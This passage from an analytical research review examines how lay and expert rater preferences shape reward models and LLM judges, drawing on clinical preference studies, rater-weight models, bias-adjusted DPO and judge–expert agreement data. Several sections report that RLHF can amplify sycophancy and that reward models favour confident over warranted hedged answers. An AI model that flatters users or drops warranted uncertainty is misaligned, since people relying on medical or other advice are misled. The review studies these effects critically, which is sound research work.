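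The surface features did slightly better than the safety ratings, but this can't show that clinicians put polish ahead of safety. The "surface" features include clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, and completeness has clinical content, because an answer about a headache that leaves out the warning signs could hurt someone. The two groups of features also mostly predict the same things. Adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises the pseudo-R² by about 0.14, and adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises it by about 0.18.

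The pattern held in the larger specialties, with surface features accounting for 54% of the explained preference in internal medicine and 66% in urology. Elhassan and colleagues infer that professional knowledge doesn't reduce the preference for fluent writing. Their study had no lay raters, so it can't show whether lay people respond to surface features more than clinicians do.

Elhassan and colleagues' comparison of whole models is weaker evidence than the comparisons of two answers to the same question, mainly because the models answered different cases. Clinicians gave electrocardiogram images only to models that could read them, and nearly 90% of the answers in that category failed on accuracy or harmlessness, so a model's failure rate depends partly on which questions it received. There are also problems with the reported results. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, was rated harmful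 or potentially misleading 18.0% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues contrast it with a "more conservative" model at 7.2%, but that model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the second most preferred. They also describe negative average safety scores among the most preferred models, while their own table shows positive averages. A figure gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and failures on harmlessness, but the values in the table yield about −0.06, practically no relationship.

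### Clinicians and formatting

MedArena, a version of Chatbot Arena for clinicians, provides a separate check on the influence of style. By November 2025, 357 doctors and other health professionals had submitted 1,571 preferences on answers to their own questions. Wu and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry formula with terms for the style of each answer, which estimate how far formatting shifts a choice after allowing for the general strength of the two models:

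| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

The coefficients are per standard deviation of difference between the answers. If two models are equally strong and one answer has one standard deviation more bold text, the predicted chance that a clinician prefers it is σ(0.631), or about 65%. With one standard deviation more lists instead, the chance is about 40%. The intervals for the other three features include zero. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but length had no clear effect after controlling for the other terms in the formula.

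Wu and colleagues stress that adjusting for style barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.96 between the ratings before and after. This is reassuring for a leaderboard but less so for training data, because a reward model learns from individual choices, and style can decide those even if its effects average out across a model's many answers. Bold text may also mark something useful, such as a dose or a warning, in which case the clinicians were not simply swayed by appearance.

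Clinicians also gave a reason for their choice in 153 cases. About a third cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy and clinical validity. These proportions are approximate because few people explained their votes and a language model sorted the reasons into categories. When both answers are correct, a clinician may also take accuracy for granted and mention only how the answers differ. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their platform records preference, not correctness, and that clinicians could favour answers that are persuasive but wrong.

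If physicians also like detail and clear layout, a judge that rewards those features has not necessarily learned a distinctively lay preference. Replacing crowdworkers with physicians while still asking only "which is better?" might leave much of that preference in place. A test for drift toward lay approval would also need experts to rate safety and accuracy separately, because their overall preference could rise along with lay approval as answers become more polished.

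### When experts disagree

Experts also disagree with one another for reasons other than carelessness. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats this disagreement as something researchers should study, not just as an error to remove from the data. Elhassan and colleagues note that clinicians may make different assumptions about risk or about facts missing from the question. On MOOVE, clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness, although accuracy might seem more objective.

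The physicians in *ClinAlign* came from many departments, most often surgery and internal medicine, so some of the split verdicts may reflect the habits of different specialties. Lyu and colleagues settled each split by majority vote, so for 44.8% of the pairs, one of the three physicians disagreed with the "clinician consensus".

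## How does a preference that raters share become part of the reward?

A small addition to the Bradley–Terry formula shows why a taste that most raters share remains in a reward model, while their individual tastes largely cancel out.

### A weight for each rater

In the standard formula, the log-odds that a rater picks A over B (the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B) equal the difference between the two scores. Suppose the choice also depends on some feature f of the answers, such as length, confidence or warmth. For rater k,

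log-odds of A over B = q(A) − q(B) + w_k · [f(A) − f(B)],

where q is the quality of an answer and w_k is the weight that rater k puts on the feature. Unlike the reliability factor β, these weights can lead a physician and a lay rater to opposite answers. Each weight has two parts:

w_k = w̄ + d_k,

where w̄ is the average weight across all raters and d_k is rater k's personal deviation from it. The deviations sum to zero.

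In the headache example, let f be 1 for the fuller answer A and 0 for the shorter answer B. Suppose B is somewhat better, so that q(A) − q(B) = −0.4. Raters who put no weight on fullness would pick A 40% of the time. Three lay raters who like full answers to different degrees might choose as follows:

| Rater | Weight on fullness | Log-odds of A | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.8 | 69% |
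| Second | 0.9 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.2 | 55% |

A reward model is trained on the pooled choices. A wins 62% of them, so the best-fitting lead for A is 0.49. This is almost exactly the quality difference plus the average weight (−0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5), because the raters' deviations from that average nearly cancel out. Three thousand raters with the same spread of weights would produce the same lead with less sampling error. To change the lead, a developer would have to recruit raters with a different average weight.

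### Why the reward can hold only the shared part

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a version of this for direct preference optimization (DPO). Its method, bias-adjusted DPO, fits a separate weight for each rater on a feature that the developer names in advance.

1. The rater term in a comparison is the sum of a shared part, w̄ · [f(A) − f(B)], and a personal part, d_k · [f(A) − f(B)].
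2. The shared part depends only on the question and the answers. Adding it to quality gives a new score, q(y) + w̄ · f(y), which is a reward function like any other. By the algebra behind DPO, some policy corresponds to that reward.
3. To hold the personal part as well, the reward would need a single number for an answer with the feature, and that number would have to equal d_k for every rater. All the deviations would then be equal, and because they sum to zero, each would be zero. So a reward can't hold the deviations unless all raters have the same weight, in which case there are none.

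The result shows what a policy could represent, but training may not produce such a policy. When Ferrara and colleagues gave the model a separate bias parameter, which ordinary DPO lacks, much of the shared part went into that parameter instead of the policy.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes can't separate a preference that raters share from quality. A quality difference of −0.4 with an average weight of 0.9 predicts the same votes as a quality difference of 0.5 with an average weight of zero. In the first case the raters overvalue a full answer, and in the second the full answer is better. More votes of the same kind can't settle which is true. Someone has to decide how much of a popular feature counts as quality, which they call a normative decision.

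### Planted and real biases

To test their method, BA-DPO, on a bias of known size, Ferrara and colleagues took questions and answers from UltraFeedback and signed each answer with a first name that suggested a woman or a man, and a Black or a white person. Sixty simulated raters with known weights then voted on the pairs. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters signed with a woman's name 46.5% of the time before DPO, 96.7% of the time after DPO, and 49% of the time with BA-DPO.

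For the names that suggested race, a third of the sixty simulated raters leaned the opposite way, but the average weight across all of them was about the same as before. DPO still moved the model from 52% to 99% in favour of the name group that the average rater preferred. Group-DRO, a method that gives extra weight to groups whose choices the model fits badly, removed only 4–18% of the shifts caused by DPO. Methods for handling disagreement can do little when most raters lean the same way.

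The real raters came from MultiPref, which identifies the person behind each judgment. Removing ties left 30,847 judgments by 227 people. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters preferred the longer one about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). DPO lengthened the Llama model's answers from an average of 310 tokens to 378, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Some of the remaining increase may be useful, because longer answers are sometimes better.

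The same raters liked Markdown formatting just as much, with log-odds of 0.98. DPO barely changed how often the Llama model used it, from 56.0% to 56.7%, which is well within the margin of error. But the reward implied by the trained policy did reflect the preference. It predicted raters' choices about 7 percentage points better when only one answer had formatting than when the two were alike in formatting. A shared preference can therefore enter a reward without visibly changing the policy's answers.

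### How a small shift grows

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could be another source of shared bias, pushing many raters' choices in the same direction, for example toward answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They don't measure such an effect in real preference data, but their arithmetic applies to any shared shift in raters' choices.

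Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick one kind of answer. If raters would otherwise pick the two kinds equally often, they now pick the favoured kind 53% of the time. The matching reward gap is ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

Shared working conditions also make raters' errors correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the size of the three-point shift, but it raises the standard error of the vote share from 1.6 percentage points to about 7, so a developer auditing the labels could easily mistake the shift for chance.

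Policy training can then enlarge the shift. In the ideal policy under the KL penalty, a reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(0.12/τ), where τ is again the price of moving away from the starting policy. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the results are:

| τ | Odds multiplied by | Final split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53:47 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77:23 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92:8 |

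The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the vote share exactly, that the answers would otherwise get equal rewards, and that training reaches the ideal policy, though real training may stop well short of it.

Real differences in quality grow too. At τ = 0.1, a 70:30 majority for the better answer becomes odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 in its favour, and a bias of 0.12 toward the worse answer only lowers them to about 1,400 to 1. A weak shared bias therefore matters most when raters otherwise see little difference between two answers, which could often happen in specialist fields. If two answers about a drug look equally good to lay raters but one omits a dangerous interaction, their votes won't reflect the omission, so nothing offsets a slight preference for the warmer tone.

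A policy also chooses among many possible answers, and a feature may occur together with others that raise or lower the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a belief that the user has expressed. To a first approximation, training makes agreement more common if the starting policy's agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than its other answers. Similarly, if confident answers gain 0.12 for their tone but lose 0.30 on average because more of them contain errors, training will at first make confidence rarer. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

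### Reward models can exaggerate raters' preferences

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so counting which ones win can't show how much a reward model relies on a single feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead used rewritten answers to test five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were rewrites, which helps cancel out the side effects of rewriting.

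Four reward models trained on the Skywork collection scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference. For four of the features, the judges were fluent English speakers from the recruitment site Prolific, who were lay raters for most purposes. The vagueness questions concerned research on language technology, and three of the paper's authors judged those pairs.

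The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the human majority. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models also preferred the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the three researchers on more than half of those pairs. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. With only 100 pairs per feature, each percentage could be off by about 10 points.

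The exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. On average, people slightly disliked these features, whereas the reward model tended to choose responses that had them.

Part of the explanation is in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, when only one answer was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. These percentages include both human and machine choices.

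Structure best fits the idea that reward models inherit raters' preferences. It was popular in the training data, the reward models preferred it 89.5% of the time, and the Prolific raters preferred it about as often. Clinicians on MedArena tended to disfavor lists, which may reflect a real difference between lay and expert taste. It may also reflect differences in method, since the clinicians judged medical answers to their own questions, and the analysis adjusted for other features statistically instead of rewriting the answers.

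Jargon doesn't fit so well, because the Prolific raters seldom preferred it when little else had changed, yet the reward models chose it more than twice as often as the raters did. In ordinary preference data, technical terms may accompany accurate detail. A reward model that can't check the detail may use the terms as a proxy for it and learn a positive weight on jargon, even if the raters' weight is zero or negative. If so, it would be wrong to infer from the reward model's choices that lay people like jargon.

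Bharadwaj and colleagues also showed that new training data can change these weights. They added 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature, with the rejected answer in each pair rewritten to contain the feature. The reward models then preferred jargon 26 percentage points less often and length 15 points less often, and their RewardBench scores barely changed.

### The penalty for expressed uncertainty

Specialists giving advice often have to say what they don't know. A physician might tell someone with a headache after a fall that it is probably harmless, but that only an examination can rule out bleeding. If a reward model gives lower scores to answers that express doubt, a policy trained on it could learn to leave out the part about the examination.

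Researchers found early on that reward models can penalise hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested an open reward model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant on short answers about capital cities. Plain phrasing such as "the answer is" averaged a score of 4.03, confident phrasing 0.82, and hedged phrasing such as "I think it's" −1.86. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently favoured the version with the higher confidence score, even when the original raters had rejected the answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a similar bias in most of the model judges it tested, though it was weaker in larger models.

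Recent reward models still have the problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them and the older OpenAssistant model on four sets of questions covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, with the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" added before some answers. An ideal reward model would still rank a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced how often the models preferred it by 9 percentage points for the older model and by 23 to 31 points for the newer ones. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, one leading model preferred the hedged correct answer only 46% of the time.

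The penalty is harder to defend because it also applies to warranted doubt. On MMLU questions, the same model preferred the correct answer without a hedge 99.7% of the time when it could identify the correct answer, and 98.6% of the time when it could not. In at least one exception to the general pattern, a reward model from the Allen Institute preferred wrong answers with a hedge to the same answers without one 63% of the time on a set of trivia-style questions.

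Fein and colleagues could largely remove the penalty for hedging without retraining. They averaged a model's activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and removed the resulting direction from the model's activations. The remaining effect was under 4 points in either direction for every model, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. In this respect, the dislike of hedging resembles the separate term w̄ · f in the rater formula. The method worked less well for sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with their correct ones or causing other problems.

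Developers can also reverse a bias, such as the one toward long answers. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems. The older reward model picked correct answers over wrong ones 49.5% of the time when the correct answers were concise and 83.7% when they were padded. For the Allen Institute's model, the rate fell from 81.2% with concise answers to 56.2% with padded ones. Its developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and they appear to have overcorrected. A newer reward model may therefore not favor long answers, even if crowdworkers in 2022 liked them.

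*Relying on the Unreliable* traces the reward model's penalty on hedging to raters. In four datasets used to train the OpenAssistant model, including Anthropic's, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), so the raters seem to have disliked doubt without preferring expressions of certainty. These differences are small compared with the gap in reward. The reward model may have amplified them, or part of the penalty may come from another source, such as pretraining.

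Leaving out a hedge can make readers more likely to rely on an answer. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw the opening words of an AI system's answers to difficult questions about capital cities, then decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on confident ones, and chose to look up hedged answers about 90% of the time.

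But "I'm not entirely sure" is a poor substitute for a clinical caveat, because it doesn't say what is uncertain or what to do about it. On MOOVE, when clinicians rated two answers differently for their handling of uncertainty, they chose the better-rated one 93% of the time. That suggests they value well-placed doubt, though they too might reject a vague disclaimer. Researchers would have to test answers with useful medical caveats to find out whether reward models penalise them.

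### Shared by lay raters or by everyone?

Physicians may share many of these leanings, and a reward model trained only on lay votes can't reveal whether they do. Ferrara and colleagues describe an extension that can express the difference. It adds an offset for the rater's class:

w_k = w̄ + g + d_k,

where g might have one value for lay raters and another for physicians. A reward model fitted to lay raters alone can absorb w̄ and the lay value of g together. Only a difference in g between the two groups would make the preference distinctively lay. The experiments on length, jargon and hedging show that reward models have these biases, and in some cases that raters shared them, but they don't measure that difference.

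If lay raters and physicians voted on the same pairs of answers, we could measure how differently they weight fullness. If lay raters pick the fuller headache answer 62% of the time and physicians pick it 35% of the time, their log-odds are about 0.5 and −0.6. When both groups respond equally strongly to quality, subtracting one from the other cancels the quality term and leaves a difference of 1.1 in their weights on fullness. We can't tell from the votes whether lay people overrate fullness by that amount or physicians underrate it, so the choice of standard remains open.

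The *ClinAlign* labels have roughly the right form, but an analysis would have to account for careless voting by users, which could be mistaken for a difference in how much they weigh length or caution.

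## Do model judges agree more with lay people or with experts?

If AI feedback reflects lay priorities, model judges should agree more with lay people than with experts when the two groups prefer different answers. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) reported this pattern for GPT-4, now an old model, in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. A 2026 study of emotional support found the opposite for two newer judges that scored answers against a clinical rubric.

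### GPT-4, dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues wrote 25 questions on dietetics, including managing diseases and food allergies, and 25 on mental health, including anxiety and bipolar disorder. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered every question. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer to each question in their field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

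The team suspected that GPT-4 had learned lay preferences from its training, so they also recruited ten lay raters per field through Prolific. These raters saw the same pairs and answered the same question about which response was better overall. The team ran GPT-4 as the judge twice, once with standard instructions and once with the persona of an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist.

| Judge's instructions | Agreement with dietitians | Agreement with lay raters, dietetics | Agreement with psychologists | Agreement with lay raters, mental health |
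|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Expert persona | 68% | 76% | 64% | 76% |

Dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and psychologists 72%. When given the persona, the judge agreed with dietitians 68% of the time and with psychologists 64%, the figures reported in the paper's abstract. With standard instructions, its agreement was four points lower in each field.

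### How much can 25 questions show?

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 4%, which is one question out of 25. The paper doesn't explain how the team combined the ten raters' choices, but this pattern suggests that they compared GPT-4's verdict on each question with a single choice for the whole group, probably the majority's. If they had counted all 250 individual choices per group, it is very unlikely that all eight percentages would be multiples of 4%.

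If the figures refer to majorities, GPT-4 with standard instructions matched the lay majority on 20 of 25 questions in each field. It matched the dietitians on 16 and the psychologists on 15. The difference between its agreement with lay people and with experts is therefore four questions in dietetics and five in mental health.

Only the questions on which the lay and expert majorities chose opposite answers can separate the two groups. On all the others, GPT-4 agreed with both or with neither. The paper doesn't give the number of contested questions, but the totals limit it:

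| Field | Fewest contested questions | GPT-4 on the lay side | Most contested questions | GPT-4 on the lay side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 4 | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| Mental health | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

GPT-4 therefore took the lay side on at least 64% of the contested questions, and possibly on all of them. But a judge that picked sides at random would side with the same group on four out of four questions 12.5% of the time, and on five out of five about 6% of the time. So neither field alone can reach the usual 5% significance threshold, whatever the overlap. For both fields together, the p-value is between 0.004 and about 0.14, depending on how many questions were contested.

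Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 from a chi-squared test but don't state what they counted. Counting 25 questions per group could not produce such a small value. Counting every rater's choice separately could, because 200 matches out of 250 against 160 out of 250 gives about 0.00007. But GPT-4 gave only one verdict per question, so ten people's choices on that question are not ten independent tests of the judge. The paper also gives the same p-value for the judge with the expert persona. In dietetics, that judge agreed with lay raters 76% of the time and with dietitians 68% of the time, which would give a p-value of about 0.05 even with 250 choices per group.

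Agreement among experts is hard to use as a baseline. The dietitians' 75% is not a multiple of 4%, so the team must have calculated it differently, perhaps by comparing experts two at a time. If two dietitians agree on 75% of questions, a single dietitian would match the majority on roughly 75–85%, depending on how the disagreements are spread across questions. GPT-4's 64% could be as much as 21 points below a typical dietitian's rate.

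A shared preference for one of the two answering models could explain part of why GPT-4 agreed with lay raters so often. Every pair contained one answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5-turbo. If GPT-4 and the lay majority each chose GPT-4o's answer on 85% of the questions, they would agree on about 75% of them even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. A kappa statistic would correct for this, but the paper gives only percentages. Careless voting can't explain the high agreement, because random errors would lower it.

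### Reasons and narrower questions

The experts and GPT-4 also explained their choices. The experts looked for inaccurate or risky advice. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of nonspecific symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems, and the most common theme in its explanations was how detailed or comprehensive an answer was. It tended to treat detail as a sign of clarity, while the experts associated clarity with short, plain answers that would not overwhelm a client.

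The contrast was only partial. Some experts also praised thorough explanations, and both they and GPT-4 favoured answers that referred the user to a professional. GPT-4's stated reasons are also weak evidence of why it chose as it did, because the team asked for them only after it had given its verdicts.

If GPT-4 departed from the experts because "better overall" was too vague, more specific questions should have brought them closer. For each pair of answers, the experts and GPT-4 also answered two questions about particular aspects of quality. With standard instructions, they agreed as follows:

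| Aspect | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 55% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 80% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 64% |
| Educational context | 55% | 60% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 67% |

Agreement on named aspects averaged about 60% in dietetics and 68% in mental health, compared with 64% and 60% for the overall question. Naming an aspect therefore did not consistently improve agreement. With about ten questions per aspect in each field, the differences between aspects may be due to chance.

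### Does an expert persona help?

The expert persona raised GPT-4's agreement with experts and lowered its agreement with lay raters, but the net change in each of the four comparisons was a single question. This is consistent with the persona moving one verdict per field from the lay side to the expert side, but it could also be chance. In mental health, agreement on clarity fell with the persona from 70% to 40%, or by about three questions.

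*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested medical personas on models that answered questions rather than judged answers. Five clinical language models had to decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. When told to act as an emergency physician or nurse, the models became up to about 20 percentage points more accurate on emergency cases, but their accuracy on primary-care cases often fell by about 10 points. Giving a model a professional title can therefore change its answers without making them more accurate.

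The same study compared model judges with clinicians. GPT-5 and two medical models ranked answers produced under different personas, and three clinicians chose between pairs of those answers. Abdullahi and colleagues selected 25 cases in which the judges unanimously preferred a medical persona and 25 in which they unanimously preferred a non-medical one. Both groups tended to prefer the medical personas on safety, which the researchers take as support for the judges. But clinicians who always agreed with the judges would have chosen the medical persona half the time, and these clinicians chose it in 77.5% of the choices made with at least 50% confidence. If those choices were still evenly divided between the two kinds of case, the clinicians agreed with the judges on at most 72.5% of them.

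The judges also rarely agreed on which persona was best in a given case, with kappas between 0 and 0.1. Their shared preference for medical personas appeared only when the team averaged over many cases, so it doesn't guarantee reliable training labels for individual comparisons.

### Newer judges with a clinical rubric

The study that points the other way is *What Users Cannot See*. GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. A clinical psychologist helped the research team develop a rubric of nine behaviours, grouped into three scales:

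- **Soothe** covers comfort, such as telling users that their feelings are understandable.
- **Reframe** covers new perspectives, such as offering another interpretation of events.
- **Endorse** covers agreement with the user's account, such as accepting their view of what caused a conflict or who was in the wrong.

For each behaviour, a rater records whether it is present and, if so, scores its strength from 1 to 4. Two recent models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, acted as judges. Two annotators from a university's professional counselling programme independently scored 60 replies. Ninety-four adults from Prolific scored the same 60 replies and 30 others, with about three people rating each reply.

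The table gives each judge's kappa with the experts' average and with the lay raters' average. Qwen's figure comes before Claude's. The last two columns roughly adjust for random disagreement within each group, as explained below.

| Scale | With experts | With lay raters | With experts, adjusted | With lay raters, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.55, 0.58 |
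| Reframe | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.39, 0.30 | 0.79, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.42 |
| Endorse | 0.63, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.34 | 0.83, 0.86 | 0.88, 0.75 |

Both judges agreed more with the experts than with the lay raters on every scale. Noise in the lay ratings explains part of this. If the agreement between two raters is r, the reliability of an average over n raters is

n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r).

For Soothe, r is 0.27 between lay raters, so an average of three has a reliability of about 0.53. Even a judge that exactly matched the scores of a very large lay panel would correlate with this average at only about √0.53, or 0.73. Dividing the judges' kappas by 0.73 gives the adjusted figures for lay raters. For two experts with an r of 0.80, the maximum correlation is 0.94, so their figures change less. The adjustment is approximate because kappa is not quite a correlation.

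After the adjustment, the judges are still closer to the experts on Soothe and Reframe. On Endorse there is no clear difference, but the adjustment is least reliable there. Agreement between individual lay raters was only 0.08, and its 95% interval includes zero.

The experts used the same rubric as the model judges, while the lay raters used a version adapted for the public. Some of the judges' agreement with the experts could therefore come from shared instructions instead of similar priorities.

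The lay raters also missed many cases of endorsement. Both experts marked a behaviour on the Endorse scale as present in 30 instances, and the lay majority recognised 18 of them (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%). The lay majority agreed with the experts more often, 86% of the time, when both experts considered such a behaviour absent.

This test used only cases on which the experts agreed. Their overall agreement on Endorse was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so two annotators are a weak standard for this scale. *What Users Cannot See* also warns that a judge's higher agreement with the experts' average doesn't mean the judge outperformed either expert, because averaging removes some individual noise.

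Lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 and 2.78 on a 0-to-4 scale. The model judges rated the friend's replies as endorsing the user's account more and reframing it less, but they did not rate which replies were better overall. The study therefore shows that recent judges can use a rubric to detect distinctions that clinical training emphasises. A developer who asked the same judges only which reply was more helpful might still get labels closer to lay preferences.

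### A broader test across language tasks

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. The tasks included rating translations, summaries and recipes. Where annotators had given graded scores, every model's scores correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts.

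This result supports the finding for GPT-4 less than it appears to, because the expert and non-expert scores came from different datasets, and the experts may have rated harder material. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, but they call this explanation speculative. They also warn that a model judge and its annotators can agree because they share a bias.

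The DICES-350 dataset allows a closer comparison because both experts and crowdworkers judged safety in it. For the six models that followed the response format most reliably, kappas ranged from −0.20 to 0.01 with experts and from −0.22 to −0.02 with crowdworkers. Three models were closer to the experts, two were closer to the crowdworkers, and one showed no difference. Agreement with both groups was near or below the level expected by chance.

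The same six models had kappas near zero on a medical safety dataset. Many models gave explanations instead of the requested labels, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid responses with random ones. Poor agreement on such topics can therefore reflect refusals to judge as well as different priorities. All the models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is what judges score in AI feedback.

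### Judges and experts in counselling and law

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared four model judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with three experts who had formal psychiatric training. Their dataset, MentalAlign-70k, covers 1,000 conversations with ten responses each, one from a person and nine from language models. Each judge scored every response from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, giving 70,000 scores.

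For each attribute, Badawi and colleagues averaged the scores given to each source of responses and checked whether a judge ranked the sources in the same order as the experts. A score of 1 on their measure means perfect consistency. The table covers five of the attributes. The second column shows how far apart the experts placed the nine models, and the last shows how much higher the judges' average scores were than the experts'.

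| Attribute | Experts' average scores for the nine models | Consistency with experts, by judge | Judges' average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.07 to 4.51 | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 3.32 to 4.76 | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 3.62 to 4.60 | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Relevance | 4.08 to 4.89 | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 4.46 to 4.96 | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

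Badawi and colleagues conclude that the judges can rank models reliably on guidance and informativeness but not on safety. The experts saw little difference in safety between the models, so small errors could easily change the order. That is a simpler explanation for the weak agreement on safety than judges neglecting professional concerns, although the result would fit that worry too. The 95% intervals are also very wide, with GPT-4o's running from 0.12 to 0.86.

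The judges' generous scores for empathy might not affect training, because points added equally to every answer cancel out when two answers are compared. They would matter if a judge gave the extra points mainly to answers with a warm tone. The averages don't show which of these happened, or how often a judge and an expert would choose the same answer in a single conversation. The study also had no lay raters, so it can't show whether the judges agree more with lay people than with experts.

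In law, model judges have agreed well with experts when given expert material to work from. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built the *LEXAM* test from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Two team members with doctoral-level legal training wrote the judging instructions and revised them until they were satisfied with GPT-4o's grading. They instructed the judge to follow the structure of the professor's model answer and to penalise errors such as invented or incorrect statutory citations.

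Fan and colleagues then used the Alternative Annotator Test, which checks whether a model agrees with the other annotators at least as well as the person it would replace does. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 consistently outperformed human judges. So did some groups of open models that used the lowest score any member gave, which limits the effect of one overly generous judge. But comparing an exam answer with a professor's solution is easier than deciding what good legal advice should contain without a reference solution. This study had no lay raters either.

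### Why might the results differ?

The field alone can't explain why the two studies that compared judges with both lay people and experts disagree. Both covered mental health, yet GPT-4 was closer to lay raters and the newer judges were closer to experts. Agreement may still vary by field, but the samples are too small to establish this. GPT-4's agreement with dietitians differed from its agreement with psychologists by only one question.

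Newer judges may be better at recognising what experts value. However, the 2026 study can't isolate the effect of a newer model, because it also changed the instructions and the material, and replaced pairwise choices with scores.

Results for the same model also vary widely. GPT-4o correlated better with non-experts than with experts in JUDGE-BENCH, ranked models on guidance much as psychiatric experts did, and outperformed human judges on law exams. Differences between model generations therefore can't fully explain the results. The task and the material given to the judge must matter too.

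Naming a criterion does not seem to be enough to make model judges agree with experts. GPT-4 agreed with experts about as often on specific aspects as on overall preference. For most datasets in JUDGE-BENCH, the models received the original annotators' instructions for rating particular qualities, and they still correlated better with non-experts. In the successful cases, judges had more help, with detailed definitions of clinical behaviours in counselling and a professor's model answer in law. Judges may follow expert standards better when those standards are spelled out, but none of these studies varied the instructions while keeping the judge, answers and raters the same.

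A developer collecting AI feedback may ask the model judge only for an overall preference. For that kind of judgment, the direct comparison between lay people and experts consists of GPT-4's verdicts on 50 questions. Those verdicts agree somewhat more with lay people than with experts, but they are weak evidence about the judges that developers use in 2026.

A better test would give an older and a newer model judge the same pairs of answers, once with a general question and once with an expert rubric. Equal numbers of lay people and experts would rate every pair, to show which group each model judge sides with when the lay and expert majorities differ. The test would need roughly 50 to 170 questions per field, depending on how many were contested, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in dietetics.

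## When a judge sides with lay people, is crowd data the cause?

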